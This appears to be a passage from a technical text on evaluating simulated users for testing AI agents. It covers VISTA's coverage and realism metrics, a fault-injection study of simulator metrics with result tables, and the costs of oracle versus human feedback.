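Testers check whether a simulated user can compare systems. Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, are more concerned with whether it explores an agent thoroughly enough to find its faults. Three of VISTA's six metrics measure coverage, meaning the variety of tools that the simulated user gets the agent to use. The simplest is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log_2 q_i}{\log_2 N}$$

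where N is the number of tools and q_i is the share of calls that go to tool i. With four tools, the score is 1 if the agent uses all of them equally, 0.5 if it divides its calls between two of them, and 0 if it uses only one. The other two coverage metrics measure how varied the order of the calls is and how much conversations with the same goal differ. The remaining metrics are realism, cost and the number of different agent failures that a language model finds in the conversations.

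Lu and colleagues compared three simulated customers of an online shop. One looked up its account details through software tools, one clicked through the website, and a hybrid did both. In 100 conversations each, with GPT-5.4 as the customer, the three exposed 64, 69 and 79 different failures respectively. A simulated user's habits can hide a fault. When asked for an order number, the hybrid customer gave only the number, and the shop's agent wrongly concluded that the order didn't exist. The customer that used only the website had seen several account pages and volunteered more details, so the agent completed the return.

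A high count of failures is useful to a developer fixing an agent, but it is a poor measure of how often real customers would have trouble, because an odd simulated user could cause failures that no real customer would. VISTA's realism score doesn't rule this out, because it measures whether the simulated user's messages are consistent with the goal, profile and knowledge in its prompt. A simulated user that faithfully follows an unrealistic profile gets a perfect score. The hybrid scored between 94.6% and 99.4% on the three kinds of consistency.

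Human ratings also favoured the hybrid slightly. For the shop, it averaged 2.04 for human-likeness on a three-point scale, compared with 1.92 and 1.97 for the other two simulators. With 50 conversations per simulator and standard deviations of about a third to a half of a point, these gaps could easily be due to chance. None of the metrics measures whether the simulator would rank two agents correctly, so VISTA and testers are better used together than as alternatives.

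### Ten deliberate faults

Metrics for simulated users can fail too. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues, from UCLA and the model-ranking company Arena, tested such metrics by adding faults to a simulated user and checking whether its scores fell. They started from real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make web apps, games, designs and other things. A simulated user with a profile of the original person repeated each session with a new agent, once without a fault in the simulated user and once with one.

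The study tested metrics from three earlier projects, SimulatorArena (2025), VISTA and SWE-Together, against ten faults. SimulatorArena uses a language model to rate how closely simulated messages resemble real ones, and compares ratings of assistants from simulated and real conversations. The study used VISTA's consistency scores but not its coverage metrics or failure count. SWE-Together tests coding agents on reconstructed sessions with developers.

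| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Approves broken work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Stops early | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| States all requirements at the start | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
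| Forgets requirements | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Writes in a different style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Debugs the agent's work | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Switches language | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Total caught | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers' own suite, which has three levels, caught all ten. The first level ranks agents by the simulated users' reactions and compares the result with a reference ranking. The second, the population level, compares the overall behaviour of simulated and real users, such as how often they report bugs. The third looks at individual traces and checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

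This perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed the suite with these faults in mind and sorted the faults by the same three levels. The rule for catching a fault was also lenient. It required only one metric whose drop had a 95% interval above zero, which favours suites with many metrics. The fault of favouring one agent lowered the new suite's ranking score by 0.04, which counted as caught, and *SimulatorArena*'s by 0.03, which counted as missed because the interval just reached zero. A fairer test would use faults that someone else invented after the suite was final.

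A stricter test supports the new ranking score for this fault. Zhou and colleagues set a threshold that let through only 5% of the groups of sessions with a biased user. The new score kept 98% of the clean groups, while the best older measure kept 10%. However, all the favoured agent's sessions had the fault in this test, and when only a tenth did, the new score was little better than guessing. Single faulty conversations were also hard to detect. At a threshold that let through 5% of them, the best metric rejected 90% of the clean conversations.

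Some faults even raised the scores. All three older suites gave higher combined scores to simulated users who approved broken work than to normal ones. Stopping early also raised the new suite's population score. The normal simulated user sent more messages than real people do, so cutting its sessions short made their length more realistic. A researcher who selected simulators by that score alone would have chosen the faulty version.

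Human raters who read transcripts of a normal and a faulty session side by side identified the faulty one 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For users who stated everything at the start, they were right exactly half the time. Asking people whether a simulated conversation looks real therefore can't replace the human check in step 7, which compares what happens to the agents.

Zhou and colleagues also scored six simulators without deliberate faults. Three versions of their own simulator each use a different language model (Sonnet 5, Terra or Luna).

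| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population | Individual traces | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

None of them led at all three levels. The overall winner, Sonnet 5, was second at ranking agents. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, SimulatorArena put about 30 in the same order as real users did, and Sonnet 5 about 26. With so few agents, a gap of four pairs may not mean much, but someone who needs a ranking should still choose by the first column instead of the last. The reference ranking came from about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent. However, the same language model judged the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias in its judgments could make the two rankings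 look more alike.

A simulated user can fail to distinguish between two agents even when nobody has deliberately built a fault into it. In one example, a user asked for a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files, while the other supplied only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

### Cost, and when an oracle is enough

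The panel is affordable for small tasks. Testing two methods with four teachers, ten runs for each combination, takes 80 runs per task, compared with 20 for the oracle alone. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that computing cost 25 dollars per Atari run, which would put the panel at 2,000 dollars and the oracle alone at 500. By the same paper's figures, training both methods five times on 5,500 human labels per run would take about 55 hours of labeling. That would cost 400 dollars at the US minimum wage, plus 250 for computing. Recruitment, fair pay and quality checks would add to this, but on such tasks the human check may well cost less than the panel.

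Human comparisons cost far more for language models, so it makes sense to settle as much as possible in simulation first. But Balog and Zhai note that building and maintaining a good simulator takes expertise and can be a significant investment. If there are only a few systems to compare, a study with people may be cheaper in the short term, while a team that evaluates a complex system every week will probably recover the cost of a simulator.

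An oracle alone is enough when the claim doesn't depend on how people err. It can show that the code works, that a reward model is too small to fit a known reward, or that removing a component slows learning even with perfect labels. It is also a reasonable first filter for a long list of methods, though there are exceptions. In *Breakout*, for example, it could have rejected a method that learns well from crowd labels.

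An oracle is also the right teacher if a program will give the feedback in actual use. For example, an agent that learns to write code from automatic tests has no human teacher during training. The evaluator has to check that the simulated teacher runs the same tests, but human mistakes don't matter until people start using the code.
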